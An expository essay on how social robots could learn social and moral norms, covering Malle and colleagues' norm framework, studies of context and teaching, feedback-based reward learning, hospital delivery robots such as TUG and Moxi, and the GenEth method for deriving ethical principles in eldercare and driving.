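# Where robots would need to learn social and moral norms: hospitals, homes, schools, public places, roads and armed forces

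## What norms are and how a robot can learn them

A robot learns norms when it acquires or revises its rules of conduct based on what the people around it tell it, how they react to it, what they do and what they have written down. Engineers normally fix a robot's rules before delivery, which is enough for a welding arm behind a fence. Over the past decade or so, researchers in robotics and cognitive science have proposed norm learning for robots that work on hospital wards, in homes and classrooms, and on pavements, among people who never chose to operate them. Most of this work is still proposals, simulations and laboratory studies.

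Suppose a nurse-assistant robot has to bring Ms. Jones her medication. It takes the right pills to the right room at the right time. It also rolls in without announcing itself and reads out the name of the drug in front of her visitor. The delivery succeeded and the conduct was bad. An ordinary planning program registers no difference, because it picks actions by the value of the state they lead to, and "medication delivered" is the same state either way. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, discuss a robot of this kind and conclude that some actions need a value of their own, apart from their results. One could object that a rude delivery leaves the patient unhappier, so the results do differ. Their answer is that the robot would then need a working model of people's states of mind, while a robot that holds the norm "announce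 yourself" can behave well without knowing why anyone cares. (The price is that it takes the community's word for it, even where the community is wrong.)

### The parts of a norm

Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction, in a given community, to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. They write it as a tuple, an ordered list, with five entries, N = (S, C, A, D_f, P).

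- S is the community. One family takes its shoes off at the door and the family next door doesn't. A newcomer has to work out whom a norm binds, and *Rational learners and parochial norms* sets out the case that people do this from the evidence, instead of assuming that whatever a group does is a rule for that group.
- C is the context. When a phone rings in a library, its owner whispers "hold on" and takes the call outside, where a normal voice is fine.
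- A is the action, which can be as narrow as offering a hand after the other person has done so, or as broad as showing respect.
- D_f is the deontic force, meaning how strongly people require or forbid the action, on a scale from -1 (forbidden) through 0 (permissible) to +1 (required). Malle and colleagues give "be efficient" a force of 0.3 as an illustration, a mild prescription that a stronger demand for politeness would override.
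- P is the prevalence, the extent to which people comply. In a coffee shop nearly everyone queues.

A norm differs from a habit in having deontic force, which means that people demand the behavior of each other. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't demand it of each other, so it is only a widespread preference. A norm also needs prevalence, so a rule posted on a sign is not a working norm if people generally ignore it. Psychologists call what people in a community actually do a descriptive norm, and what they demand of each other an injunctive norm. The two can differ, so a robot that learns only by copying people, for example in traffic, observes the descriptive norm and has to guess the injunctive one.

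The same format can describe both social norms, which govern manners and coordination, such as queuing and knocking first, and moral norms, which govern harm, fairness, honesty and rights. The two kinds overlap. Knocking on a patient's door, for example, is good manners and also protects her privacy.

### Why context matters so much

Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, proposed that people learn norms flexibly, store them in a structured form, activate them according to context and keep updating them. Later work from Brown University includes two experiments that mainly concern context.

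In the norm-listing experiment, 80 online participants each saw pictures of four everyday scenes from a set of eight that included a library, a beach, a cave and a restaurant. For each picture, they had up to a minute to type either what one is "supposed to do here" or what one is "not allowed to do here". Malle and colleagues then took the ten prescriptions and ten prohibitions that participants agreed on most for each scene, giving 80 of each. Seventy of the prescriptions (87.5%) appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the prohibitions (46%). The average prohibition also appeared in about one other scene.

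In the norm-detection experiment, 100 people saw a scene and then 14 actions, half from that scene's own list and half from other scenes' lists. They pressed a key to say whether each action was prescribed in that scene or, in another condition, prohibited. They recognised the scene's own prescriptions quickly and almost unanimously, and rejected those from other scenes about half the time. The difference between the two sets was much smaller for prohibitions. People also answered more slowly in that condition, and were no faster for the scene's own prohibitions than for those from other scenes.

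If nearly nine in ten of the central prescriptions each belong to a single place, one list of norms for every place would be mostly wrong or irrelevant wherever the robot was. It makes more sense to store norms by context. Malle and colleagues describe such a store, called a norm base, as a cube whose dimensions are contexts, actions and deontic forces. The robot identifies its context and loads the matching slice. The difficulty is then in identifying the context, which is often more specific than a room. A patient's room, for example, calls for different but overlapping sets of norms depending on whether the patient is alone, with a doctor or with a visitor.

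The 87.5% needs some caution, because a cave and a restaurant have little in common, and two rooms on one hospital corridor would surely share more. The participants also judged photographs and reported what one ought to do, so the figures describe injunctive norms rather than observed behaviour. Agreement also depends on how the question is asked. In an earlier pair of studies on permissions, Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, found that only 32% of participants listed using computers among the things one may do in a library. When other participants judged the library's seven most-listed permissions directly, including using computers, they affirmed them 99% of the time. A designer who only asks people to list their norms will therefore miss many that everybody holds.

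Prohibitions are harder to learn than prescriptions, at least by watching. In a well-behaved community hardly anyone violates them, and the absence of a behavior is only weak evidence that it is prohibited. A robot on a hospital ward may never see anyone sing opera or go through visitors' handbags, but only going through handbags is strictly prohibited. Teachers don't fully make up for this gap. Participants in the listing experiment listed about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene.

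People can infer some norms by watching others. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) models an observer who assumes that each person has their own desires but that everyone in the same setting acts under the same constraints. The model predicted people's guesses about unstated norms very well in two scenarios. If six people on different errands all walk around a lawn instead of across it, a shared rule is a better explanation than six people happening to prefer the longer route. But this inference works only when people visibly go out of their way to follow a norm, which they don't do when they leave someone else's handbag alone.

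### Routes by which a norm can reach a robot

In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues describe the ways a person can teach a robot a skill. Most of what they say about the strengths of each also applies to teaching norms, though norms add some complications.

Instruction is the most direct way to teach a robot a norm. "When you bring medication, announce yourself" specifies a context and an action, and a word like "must" or "should" conveys how binding the norm is. Instruction can also teach a prohibition before anyone has broken it. However, the robot has to connect the words with what its cameras show, which researchers call language grounding. People also tend to leave out what they find obvious, which is a large part of what a robot doesn't know.

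With evaluative feedback, the person only rates how good or bad an action was, which takes almost no effort. But if the robot gets a thumbs-down after entering Ms. Jones's room, it can't tell whether the problem was the entry itself, the timing or the volume, and two nurses may rate the same entry in opposite ways. A correction adds the better alternative, if the teacher can identify the error. Ranking several attempts suits qualities like politeness that people can compare but not measure, though if two attempts are both rude, one still ranks higher. Malle and colleagues would gather feedback in a norm-learning game, where the robot proposes a plan in simulation and people respond before the plan affects anyone.

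Demonstration gives the robot concrete examples, either from watching people or from being steered through the task. The examples cover only the situations that came up and, for the reason above, contain few prohibitions. What is allowed also depends on role. A nurse may lift a blanket to check a wound, but that doesn't mean a delivery robot may. The Brown experiments included the role of the person in the picture as part of the context for this kind of reason, but nobody on the ward has ever demonstrated a robot's role.

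Social reward covers the smiles, thanks, frowns and turned backs that people give without meaning to teach. A robot can treat these reactions as reward in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Such signals are plentiful but ambiguous, since a patient who frowns may be in pain rather than unhappy with the robot.

The newest way for a robot to acquire norms is from text. A large language model is trained on a great deal of writing about how people should behave, and a vision-language model, which also learns from images, can propose an action for the scene in front of it. A robot that uses such a model starts out with norms that nobody on site taught it. The weak entry in the tuple is S, because the community behind the text is whoever wrote it. People also write more about rules and breaches of rules than about ordinary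 compliance, so the text provides little information about prevalence on a particular ward or in a particular family. Some developers add a robot constitution, a list of behavioural rules in ordinary language. A robot with a constitution follows written norms, but it doesn't learn norms from the constitution unless someone revises the list in the light of what happens on site.

Baraka and colleagues write that users can often customise a robot through simple interfaces, but that no existing robot can be taught as flexibly as a pet, a child or a junior colleague.

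### When the teachers disagree

All these routes assume that the people around the robot agree well enough to teach it something, but often they won't. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle deal with this in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* by attaching to each norm an interval of belief [α, β] between 0 and 1. The lower end α is the support for the norm so far, and the upper end β is 1 minus the support against it. A norm for which the robot has no evidence gets [0, 1]. The scheme comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematics of evidence that allows for "don't know" as well as yes and no.

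Each new piece of evidence updates both ends of the interval to a weighted average of the old value and the value the new source indicates. Suppose the norm is "talking is permissible in the library", and the old value has a weight of 0.9 and the new source 0.1. The robot starts at [0, 1]. When a patron talks, that counts as a yes, and the interval becomes [0.1, 1]. When a librarian then says no, it becomes [0.09, 0.9]. The interval narrows with every observation and shifts toward the answer with more support.

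The researchers fed this algorithm the answers of real participants, 42% of whom had said that talking was permissible in a library. The simulated agent ended with the interval [0.27, 0.64] for talking and [0.63, 1.0] for reading, on which participants were unanimous. Both intervals are 0.37 wide, so the width reflects the amount of evidence, while disagreement moves the interval towards the middle. A robot could therefore respond to a wide interval by observing more, and to a narrow one near the middle by asking somebody in charge.

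A second simulated agent, near the door of a boardroom, was unsure whether it was still in the library. Everyone in the data thought talking was fine in a boardroom, and the agent counted some of that evidence towards the library. This made it more confident but less accurate. Its final interval for talking in the library, [0.57, 0.78], is narrower than the one above and doesn't contain the true 42%.

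The calculation can weight sources by reliability, but someone has to set the weights. On a hospital ward, this means deciding how much a patient's view counts compared with a consultant's. In the demonstration, all participants counted equally. The calculation also doesn't show why opinion is split when an interval falls near the middle. Some people may have been thinking of a library's checkout desk and others of its reading room. In that case, the average describes neither place, and the robot should treat them as separate contexts.

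### A robot that needs company

Rolf, Crook and Steil (2018), in *From social interaction to ethical AI*, think the debate about machine ethics has focused too much on dilemmas over which people themselves disagree. They would instead ask what behaviour people find socially acceptable. They propose giving a robot a need for social contact, so that it has a reason to respond to a frown. An internal variable could represent this need, falling when people avoid the robot and rising when they engage with it. The robot would then benefit from behaving acceptably, because people keep company with those who do.

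They themselves raise two problems with using reinforcement learning for this. First, it adds rewards up, so good conduct can offset a harm. If a friendly greeting earns 1 point and shoving a patient loses 8, a robot that gives ten greetings and one shove still ends up with 2 points. These numbers are only an illustration, but a larger penalty would only raise the number of greetings needed to offset it. Second, reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and a robot must not learn that hurting people is wrong by hurting someone and observing the reaction.

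The offsetting problem has partial remedies. Malle and colleagues would give no reward for compliance, only penalties for violations, so that a robot can't build up credit. Their planner still adds up penalties, so several mild norms could together outweigh a strong one. They suggest a threshold of deontic force below which the robot consults a supervisor before it trades norms against each other. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, would keep safety, fairness and efficiency as separate quantities and first apply a hard filter that blocks forbidden actions whatever their reward. They leave open whether standard reinforcement learning can avoid eventually combining these quantities into one number.

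Simulation and the hard filter both help with the problem of harmful trials, but the filter's contents can't come from social reward. It seems that a robot needs to get its most serious prohibitions from instruction or written rules before it meets anyone, and can learn from social reward in matters where a mistake would only earn a frown. The need for company may also be a problem, because a robot that is short of company has a reason to seek it out, even from a patient who is trying to sleep.

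Norm learning also makes a robot difficult to approve. The designer of an ordinary product ensures that it complies before it is sold, but *From social interaction to ethical AI* points out that a machine that later changes through contact with people cannot be vetted in the same way. Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether the system meets its written specification, for example whether the robot ever enters a room without announcing itself. Model checking can answer this by searching the states that a formal model of the robot can reach, and a runtime monitor can watch for violations during operation; Ghasemi and Crowley recommend both. Validation checks whether the system and its specification do what the affected people need. If patients don't want a spoken announcement at three in the morning, a robot that makes one every time would pass verification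 but fail validation. Norm learning changes the specification while the robot is at work, so both checks have to be repeated. An inspector can at least read a norm base, which is not possible with the weights of a neural network.

### Does a robot need moral competence at all?

Some philosophers object to the project itself, before any of these difficulties arise. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, oppose robots that reason morally on their own, without a person's input at the time and on matters beyond safety. They grant that robots will work in places where lives are at stake, but argue that this doesn't give the robots a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training to be safe and reliable, but nobody asks it to reason about ethics. The AI system Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, and the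 human operator decides what to do. To prevent harm, they say, society has always used guards, sensors and limits on where people may use dangerous machines. Lawn mowers have blade guards, for example, and daycare centres don't have chainsaws.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also find a tension between two arguments that advocates make for moral machines, that robots will be too complex to predict and that moral competence will make the public trust them. It is odd to ask people to trust a machine because nobody can predict what it will do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Amanda Sharkey, a robot ethicist whose work they draw on, likewise objects to calling such machines "ethical" and asks for safe ones. She thinks responsibility has to stay with people.

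Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that safety isn't enough in three kinds of case. A robot can be safe, in that it never pushes anyone into a river, and still fail to rescue someone who has fallen in. A robot that allocates scarce medicine has to weigh one patient's safety against another's. And a robot built only for safety would press a patient to take every dose, though she has a right to refuse. When there is no time to hand such a choice to a human, or some other good reason not to, they think the robot needs an explicit representation of ethical considerations. They accept that a toaster doesn't need one. To the objection that people disagree about ethics, they answer that people also agree on a good deal, and make moral judgments despite their disagreements.

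Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's objections have most weight against robots that would settle moral conflicts alone. They seem unlikely to want a moratorium on a robot that stores "knock first, force 0.8", even though it represents a norm explicitly. Limiting where a machine may operate is also a better remedy for chainsaws than for a ward robot, which has to go where people are to be useful. Formosa and Ryan's examples, however, partly assume what is in dispute, since a hospital could simply decline to let a robot allocate medicine. The main question is whether a person can make the decision in time. When a patient refuses her pills on a staffed ward, the robot can report it to a nurse, much as Corti reports to an operator, but in a private flat at night there may be no nurse to tell.

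If that is right, nobody can settle the matter for robots in general, and we have to consider each place where they would work. How much do the norms vary from one ward, family or town to the next? Who would teach the robot, and with what authority? How much harm could its worst mistake do? And how could anyone test whether it complies, both when it arrives and after a year of learning from whoever happened to be there?

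## Hospital wards: robots that fetch and deliver among patients and staff

In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) studied a hospital where the same delivery robot did well in some units and badly in others. The robot was a TUG, a box on wheels made by Aethon. It carries drugs or linen through corridors and lifts on its own and announces its arrival aloud. Its behaviour was fixed, so it drove and announced itself the same way in every unit.

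The study was ethnographic, so the researchers worked from what they saw and heard in the hospital. According to *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, a review of 47 publications, the researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds categories from the material instead of testing a hypothesis. They compared medical units with post-partum units, where mothers recover after giving birth.

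Staff on the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions, and the robot could not tell when it was interrupting. *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post about the study, quotes some of them. One person on an oncology ward was on the phone while the robot kept announcing its arrival, and threatened to kick it in the camera; some colleagues did kick it. Another staff member said, "It doesn't have the manners we teach our children." On the calmer post-natal ward, a worker called the same machine "my buddy".

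The robot also caused practical problems. Boinot (2010), in *A robot as a co-worker?*, explains that it came at fixed hours and needed someone to load its linen. On the oncology ward that person was often away taking a patient to the operating room, while the post-natal unit always had someone there. Clutter and traffic on the medical units also led to breakdowns and collisions, and staff there felt that the robot's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. The nursing review describes a similar result from an intensive care unit, where a medication robot gave nurses extra tasks.

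A robot that learned norms could have found out when to stay silent, who should give way and where not to park. Nurses in both kinds of unit disliked the robot standing in a corridor for minutes at a time because they feared it would be in the way in an emergency. Learning norms wouldn't have put anyone beside the linen or cleared the corridor, though. The units also differed in their patients, workload and use of space, so the study can't show how much of the hostility learning norms would have removed.

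Aethon was using the findings to improve the robot's design, according to *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2010). But a single improved design may not suit both kinds of unit, because the people in them wanted different things. Hospitals also differ, and *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) warns that results from one deployment don't carry over to another hospital unless its workflow and resources are comparable.

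### Training a nurse's assistant

Malle and colleagues propose collecting the norms of the place where the robot will work, then letting people there correct those norms before the robot arrives. Their running example is a nurse's assistant.

The first stage produces a starting norm base, which nobody expects to be complete. The designers decide which community the robot will join and what its role will be. They then use the listing and detection experiments described earlier to ask members of that community about the norms of each context, and add norms from nursing textbooks, hospital manuals and interviews. A dozen or so broad contexts, such as the hallway, the nurses' break room and a patient's room, are enough to begin with.

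In the second stage, the norm base goes into a program that can plan tasks but has no body. The third stage is the norm-learning game. A teacher from the workplace where the robot will be used might type that the robot is at the front desk and that the supervising nurse has asked it to take Ms. Jones her medication. The program proposes a series of actions, and the teacher comments on them. The first version of the game is deliberately narrow. The teacher states the context, so the program doesn't have to recognise it, and can add actions only from a fixed list. The teacher can also make only a few kinds of comment, which correspond to the errors the game is meant to correct.

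The program may get the context wrong, for instance by treating a room with a visitor as one where the patient is alone. The teacher then names the right context and may point out what distinguishes it. The program may also identify the context correctly but lack one of its norms, which the teacher then adds. Malle and colleagues give the example of a robot that collects pain medication but has no norm requiring the chief physician's permission. Finally, the program may have the right norms but give them the wrong deontic force. If it enters through an open door before announcing itself, the teacher says that announcing matters more, and the program keeps both norms but adjusts their force.

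The game is suited to teaching prohibitions, which are hard to learn by watching, because mistakes in it hurt nobody. The program can also compare what its teachers have told it, point out contradictions and ask for clarification. The corrected set of norms is called the refined norm base.

In the fourth stage, the designers repeatedly extend and evaluate the program, adding abilities such as recognising its context from photos and later from videos. The game also moves into virtual reality, where people wearing headsets watch a simulated robot work in hospital hallways and patients' rooms. The designers would put the norm base into a physical robot only after these evaluations had shown that the robot reliably obeyed norms and was trustworthy to its users. The robot would then keep updating its norms on the ward. Malle and colleagues don't say how reliable it would have to be before deployment,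 and in 2020 they wrote that the model had yet to be fully tested.

### Weighing one norm against another

Even a refined norm base will contain norms that conflict. "Be quiet" and "announce yourself when bringing medicine" are both sensible norms for a patient's room. A robot could treat the second as an exception to the first. Otherwise it has to weigh them, and Malle and colleagues would have it choose the action that reaches the goal while violating norms as little as possible.

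They include efficiency in the same calculation by treating "be efficient" as one more norm and asking the community how much force it has. This avoids converting politeness into units of time. An engineer can measure saved time or energy, but the value of politeness has no natural unit and changes with the situation.

Suppose the robot is at Ms. Jones's door with her medicine. "Announce yourself" has a force of 0.8, "be quiet" 0.4 and "be efficient" 0.3 (the numbers here are invented). Announcing itself makes noise and takes time, so it breaks the last two norms, while entering silently breaks only the first. Now suppose she is asleep, which raises "be quiet" to 0.9.

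| Action | Norms it breaks | Cost if she is awake | Cost if she is asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce, then enter | Be quiet, be efficient | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 |
| Enter silently | Announce yourself | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The robot announces itself if Ms. Jones is awake and enters silently if she is asleep. It switches to entering silently when the force of "be quiet" reaches 0.5, only 0.1 above its value when she is awake. A ward's staff probably couldn't state their norms to within a tenth of a point, so small errors in the learned forces could change what the robot does. An error about the context is worse, because a robot that doesn't notice that Ms. Jones is asleep will wake her even if every number in its norm base is right.

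The result also depends on which actions the robot can take. If it could wait outside and message the nurse, it might break only "be efficient", with a penalty of 0.3, which would be lower than the penalty for either of the other options in both cases. A norm about giving medicine on time would raise that penalty. A planner can't find this solution unless someone has included it in the list of actions.

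Malle and colleagues suggest that the robot consult a supervisor when a norm's force is below 0.5. Taken literally, this would have the robot call a nurse about noise and speed, the two weakest norms in the example. It seems more useful for the robot to ask when a strong norm is about to be overridden, or when the totals are as close as 0.7 and 0.8.

### How people teach a simulated assistant

The norm-learning game assumes that people will correct a robot in ways it can use. *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. At each point they could instruct the robot or evaluate the action it proposed, and 89.5% of them used both methods. They switched between the two in response to the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress so far. In *When People Teach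 a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, Chi and Malle (2023) add that the teachers' growing trust in the robot also affected their choice.

A learning program that accepts only ratings or only instructions therefore discards much of what most teachers would offer. The experiment doesn't show how much teaching a nurse would do during a shift without being recruited for it.

Teaching a robot also affects how much the teacher trusts it. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned people either to teach a virtual robot interactively or to supervise it. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making many mistakes to almost none, and participants reported their trust along the way. Compared with supervisors, teachers lost less trust during the early mistakes, came to trust the robot more on additional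 tasks, and gave themselves more credit for its improvement. This was true even when the robot learned slowly.

A hospital might welcome this, since staff who give up on a robot in its first week won't teach it anything. But the experimenters controlled how well the robot performed, so the difference between the two groups came from taking part in the teaching, which is no evidence that a robot is competent. A nurse who has spent two weeks teaching a robot to enter rooms politely may be readier to let it identify the right patient. That is a separate skill, and errors in it are far more dangerous.

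### Learning from instructions and ratings together

*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) presents an algorithm that uses both kinds of feedback. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues explain the mechanics in a short report from the same year, *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*.

The robot keeps an estimate of a reward function, R(φ(s); w). Here s is the robot's situation, φ(s) describes it by features such as the type of room, and the weights w represent how good or bad each feature is. From the weights, the robot works out how much reward each action would bring in the long run. It uses the results to set a policy, π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. Actions with more expected reward get a higher probability.

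When the teacher instructs the robot, she names the action it should have taken. The robot stores this and changes the weights to make all the instructed actions as probable as possible under its policy. When she evaluates it instead, she gives a score f to the action it took, and the robot changes the weights to reduce −f · log π(a|s). This makes the action more probable if f is positive and less probable if f is negative, with a larger change the further f is from zero.

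Suppose the robot is at a closed door, with a 0.7 probability of going in and a 0.3 probability of waiting. A nurse can say "wait", which raises the probability of waiting, or let it go in and give it a score of −2, which lowers the probability of going in. Both change the same weights, so the lesson also applies at other doors with the same features. This reduces the teaching needed, provided the features distinguish rooms that call for different behavior. A robot that can't tell an isolation room from an ordinary one will apply what it learns about one to the other.

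Hsiung and colleagues tested the method with a simulated robot and simulated teachers. The robot had to cross a five-by-ten grid without entering squares of forbidden colours. A wide range of mixtures of instruction and evaluation worked well. More instruction tended to reduce violations, while more evaluation tended to help the robot reach its goal. The best compromise was 70% instruction and 30% evaluation.

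The results depended more on what the teacher was scoring. One simulated teacher rated the long-term prospects of the robot's current policy, but the robot treated each score as a rating of its last step. With this teacher, robots that planned far ahead reached the goal but broke many norms, while short-sighted ones broke few norms but rarely reached the goal. When another teacher compared only the latest step with ideal behaviour, the far-sighted robots learned both to reach the goal and to respect the norms. So a nurse who gives a low score because the whole morning has gone badly could teach the robot something she didn't intend.

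The later paper also found that the robot learned faster and better when teachers could tell it which rooms were acceptable instead of guiding it through each one. A ward sister would brief a new porter in much the same way.

A grid with coloured squares leaves out much of what the Brown group wants from a norm. The reward depends on the square the robot enters, while Malle and colleagues argued that norms give value to actions themselves. The grid can represent "Announce yourself before entering" only if the description of the situation records whether the robot has already announced itself. Hsiung and colleagues also mention, in their survey of earlier work, that different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour. An inspector who watches a robot stay out of a room therefore can't tell, for example, whether it has learned to respect privacy or only to avoid blue doors.

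### Whose instructions count on a ward

Each simulated teacher had one consistent idea of good behaviour. Hsiung and colleagues leave disagreement among real teachers for later work, and suggest that the robot might ask people to settle it. On a ward, the robot would meet such disagreement on the first day. A nurse might tell it to speak up because a patient is hard of hearing, and the patient in the next bed might scowl at it. A doctor might want it out of the corridor where a porter has just told it to wait. A well-meaning visitor might ask it which drug it has brought.

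If all of this went into one set of weights with equal standing, the most talkative people would have the most influence, and on many wards these would be visitors and bored patients. A hospital could instead limit what each group may teach. A patient might decide how loudly the robot speaks at her own bed and whether it comes in during a visit. The nurses of a unit could teach it the unit's routines. Rules about drugs and records would come from the hospital in writing, and nobody on the ward could train them away. Such a scheme requires the robot to know who is speaking, and to keep a norm that holds for one bed separate from a norm that holds for the unit. (Whether a robot should press a patient who refuses her medicine belongs with the care of older people, where it comes up daily.)

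Confidentiality belongs among the written rules. A robot can't safely learn by trial and error not to read out a drug's name in front of a visitor, because its first mistake would reveal the drug. Social reward would also be misleading, since a visitor who asked might smile and thank the robot for answering. Learning from people's reactions creates a second risk, because the robot has to observe and perhaps store them, and on a ward this means records of sick people's faces, voices and conversations. A norm-learning game with volunteers avoids most of that risk, which is another reason to do as much of the teaching as possible before the robot arrives.

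Hospitals already use simpler protection against the most serious errors. A person needs a unique ID and a fingerprint to open a compartment of a TUG at a hospital in Missouri, according to the Catholic Health Association's *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals*. The nursing review describes another robot, WDBOT, that brings medication to the patient together with a nurse, who checks it and confirms on a tablet before the patient gets it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins prefer such safeguards to moral reasoning in machines, and they seem to be right about wrong drugs and wrong patients, though a fingerprint reader doesn't help a robot behave well around a sleeping patient or a nurse on the phone.

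The hospital could also use the game to test the refined norm base, running it through the same simulated deliveries before deployment and after every few weeks of learning. One delivery could involve a sleeping patient, another a visitor and a third an emergency in the corridor. Nurses from the unit would judge the proposed actions without knowing which version of the norm base had produced them. This wouldn't catch failures to recognise a real room, so somebody would also have to follow the robot around.

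### What delivery robots do in 2026

The hospital robots now at work don't seem to use any of this. Moxi, made by Diligent Robotics, carries blood samples, supplies and medication. It weighs 300 pounds, is about five feet tall, and has LED eyes and an arm for doors and lifts. According to Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, Diligent reports nearly 100 robots in more than 25 American hospital systems and over 1.3 million completed tasks. Serve Robotics, which runs food-delivery robots, bought Diligent in January 2026 for $29 million. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had deployed Moxi; five confirmed that they still used it, and the others didn't reply.

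Diligent's founders came from research on social robots and wanted a machine that would respond to people's requests in a "socially intelligent" way. Nurses at MultiCare, a hospital system in Washington state that had 14 Moxis at the peak of its trial, had more basic complaints. The robot got lost and stalled in front of lifts, and at one hospital it eventually needed a handler. A nurse at another said it followed a colleague into a lift and wedged her into a corner, and she couldn't get out until it reached its floor. One nurse said nurses mostly used it to send candy to other floors. Intensive care nurses stopped giving it blood samples, because a late sample is useless and they would have had to draw blood again from a critically ill patient.

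One of the hospitals stopped using Moxi in July 2024 and another in August 2025. *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* reports that the administration found the robots didn't make sense financially. Andrea Thomaz, Diligent's chief executive, told Proof News that MultiCare was an important early partner whose hospitals helped the company refine how the robot uses lifts.

Unlike the participants in the Brown experiment, these nurses trusted the robot less as they got to know it, and they were right to, given the evidence they had. They couldn't correct it themselves, although Diligent kept engineers on site to do so. Norm learning might have helped with the incident in the lift, which was partly a breach of manners, since most people wouldn't board a lift in a way that traps someone in the corner. But it wouldn't have helped the robot find the laboratory, so it doesn't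 follow that norm learning would have saved the trial.

Artificial intelligence in Moxi's software helps it adapt to a new hospital. The adaptation that Proof News describes is in how the robot finds its way around, and Serve's chief executive also wants to use the robots' data to improve models of indoor navigation. Nothing in these accounts suggests that ward staff can teach Moxi a norm or that it changes its behavior when people object. The evidence on TUG is older, from early 2023, when CHA described staff programming its stops before sending it out. TUG follows instructions and a fixed routine.

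Newer machines work in much the same way. In *Nurses' Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, published in April 2026, the person in the nurse's role picked a room in an app and loaded the robot at a set place. The robot drove to the room, signalled its arrival and waited for the patient to confirm before handing over the items. Waiting for confirmation is considerate, but the developers had programmed that step in advance.

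Long trials of hospital robots are uncommon. The nursing review found 39 assistive systems in publications up to 2022, only seven of which were in practical use. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* notes that few such systems have had long field tests, and cites a medication robot that ran on two units for 125 days. A robot that learned norms would need a trial at least that long, because some of the most important situations, such as a resuscitation in the corridor or a death in a shared room, may come up only a few times a year on a given unit.

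## Care of older people: reminders, refusals and calls for help

A woman of 82 who lives alone tells her care robot that she doesn't want her evening pill. The robot can accept that, remind her again in an hour, or tell her daughter or a nurse. Most people would leave the choice to her if the pill is a painkiller, but perhaps not if it protects her against a second stroke. If she has dementia, she may be refusing because she thinks she has already taken it. Telling someone what she does in her own flat intrudes on her privacy, and help may take an hour to arrive.

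Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a small humanoid robot called Nao to make this choice. According to the trade site AZoRobotics, the robot weighs the risk of a missed dose against respect for the patient's autonomy. If the patient refuses a painkiller, the robot accepts the refusal, but if the medicine is vital, it insists or reports to an overseer. It is hard to find a rule for the cases in between, and the Andersons had a program derive one from ethicists' judgments.

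### From verdicts on cases to a principle

*MedEthEx* (2006), by Anderson, Anderson and Armen, describes a system that advised health workers. It started from the principles of the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress: respect autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be just. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning it holds unless another outweighs it, so the list alone can't settle a conflict. They tried the system on a type of dilemma with 18 possible combinations of three duties. From four training cases, it produced a principle that gave an answer, though not necessarily the right one, for all the others. According to a summary on the site CogSci Summaries, a later system, EthEl, used the method to decide when a robot should remind a patient and when a refusal warrants contacting an overseer.

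Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, turned the method into a program that ethicists can use for any kind of dilemma. Each action gets a whole number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Their worked example is a car that could take control from its driver. The choice is much like the one a robot faces when someone refuses a pill, since the machine either respects the person's decision or overrides it.

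Suppose there is an object ahead and the driver has moved into another lane, which is clear. Each action gets a score for preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, in that order. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving her alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers leaving her alone. GenEth subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's and stores the result, (0, 0, 2), as a positive example. It also stores the reverse, (0, 0, −2), as a negative example.

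The program then looks for a principle that accepts every positive example and rejects every negative one. This is called inductive logic programming, because the program infers a logical rule from examples. It starts with a principle that accepts everything. The minimum for each duty is −2, so an action may be up to 2 points worse on any duty and still count as preferable. The program then raises these minimums until the principle rejects the negative example. Here it only needs to raise the minimum for autonomy to −1.

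In the second case the driver keeps drifting in and out of her lane with nothing ahead. Taking control now scores (1, 1, −1) and leaving her alone (1, −1, 1), and the ethicist wants the car to take control. The difference is (0, 2, −2), which the first principle would reject because it gives up too much autonomy. The program therefore adds a second clause. After two cases, the learned principle is that one action is preferable to another if

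- its score for staying in lane is at least 1 higher, or
- its scores for staying in lane and for autonomy are each no more than 1 lower.

With six cases, the principle has five clauses. One clause favours stopping a speeding driver unless that would be noticeably worse at preventing harm. In one of the cases, the driver was rushing a passenger to hospital.

People can read a principle in this form, and the program can trace each clause back to the cases behind it. But a principle drawn from six cases can have flaws that those cases don't reveal. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a pedestrian. Holding the car in its lane scores better on lane-keeping, and letting her swerve scores better on preventing harm. Each action satisfies a different clause, so the principle ranks each above the other. Anderson and Anderson expect more cases to refine the principle, though people will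 have to think of those cases.

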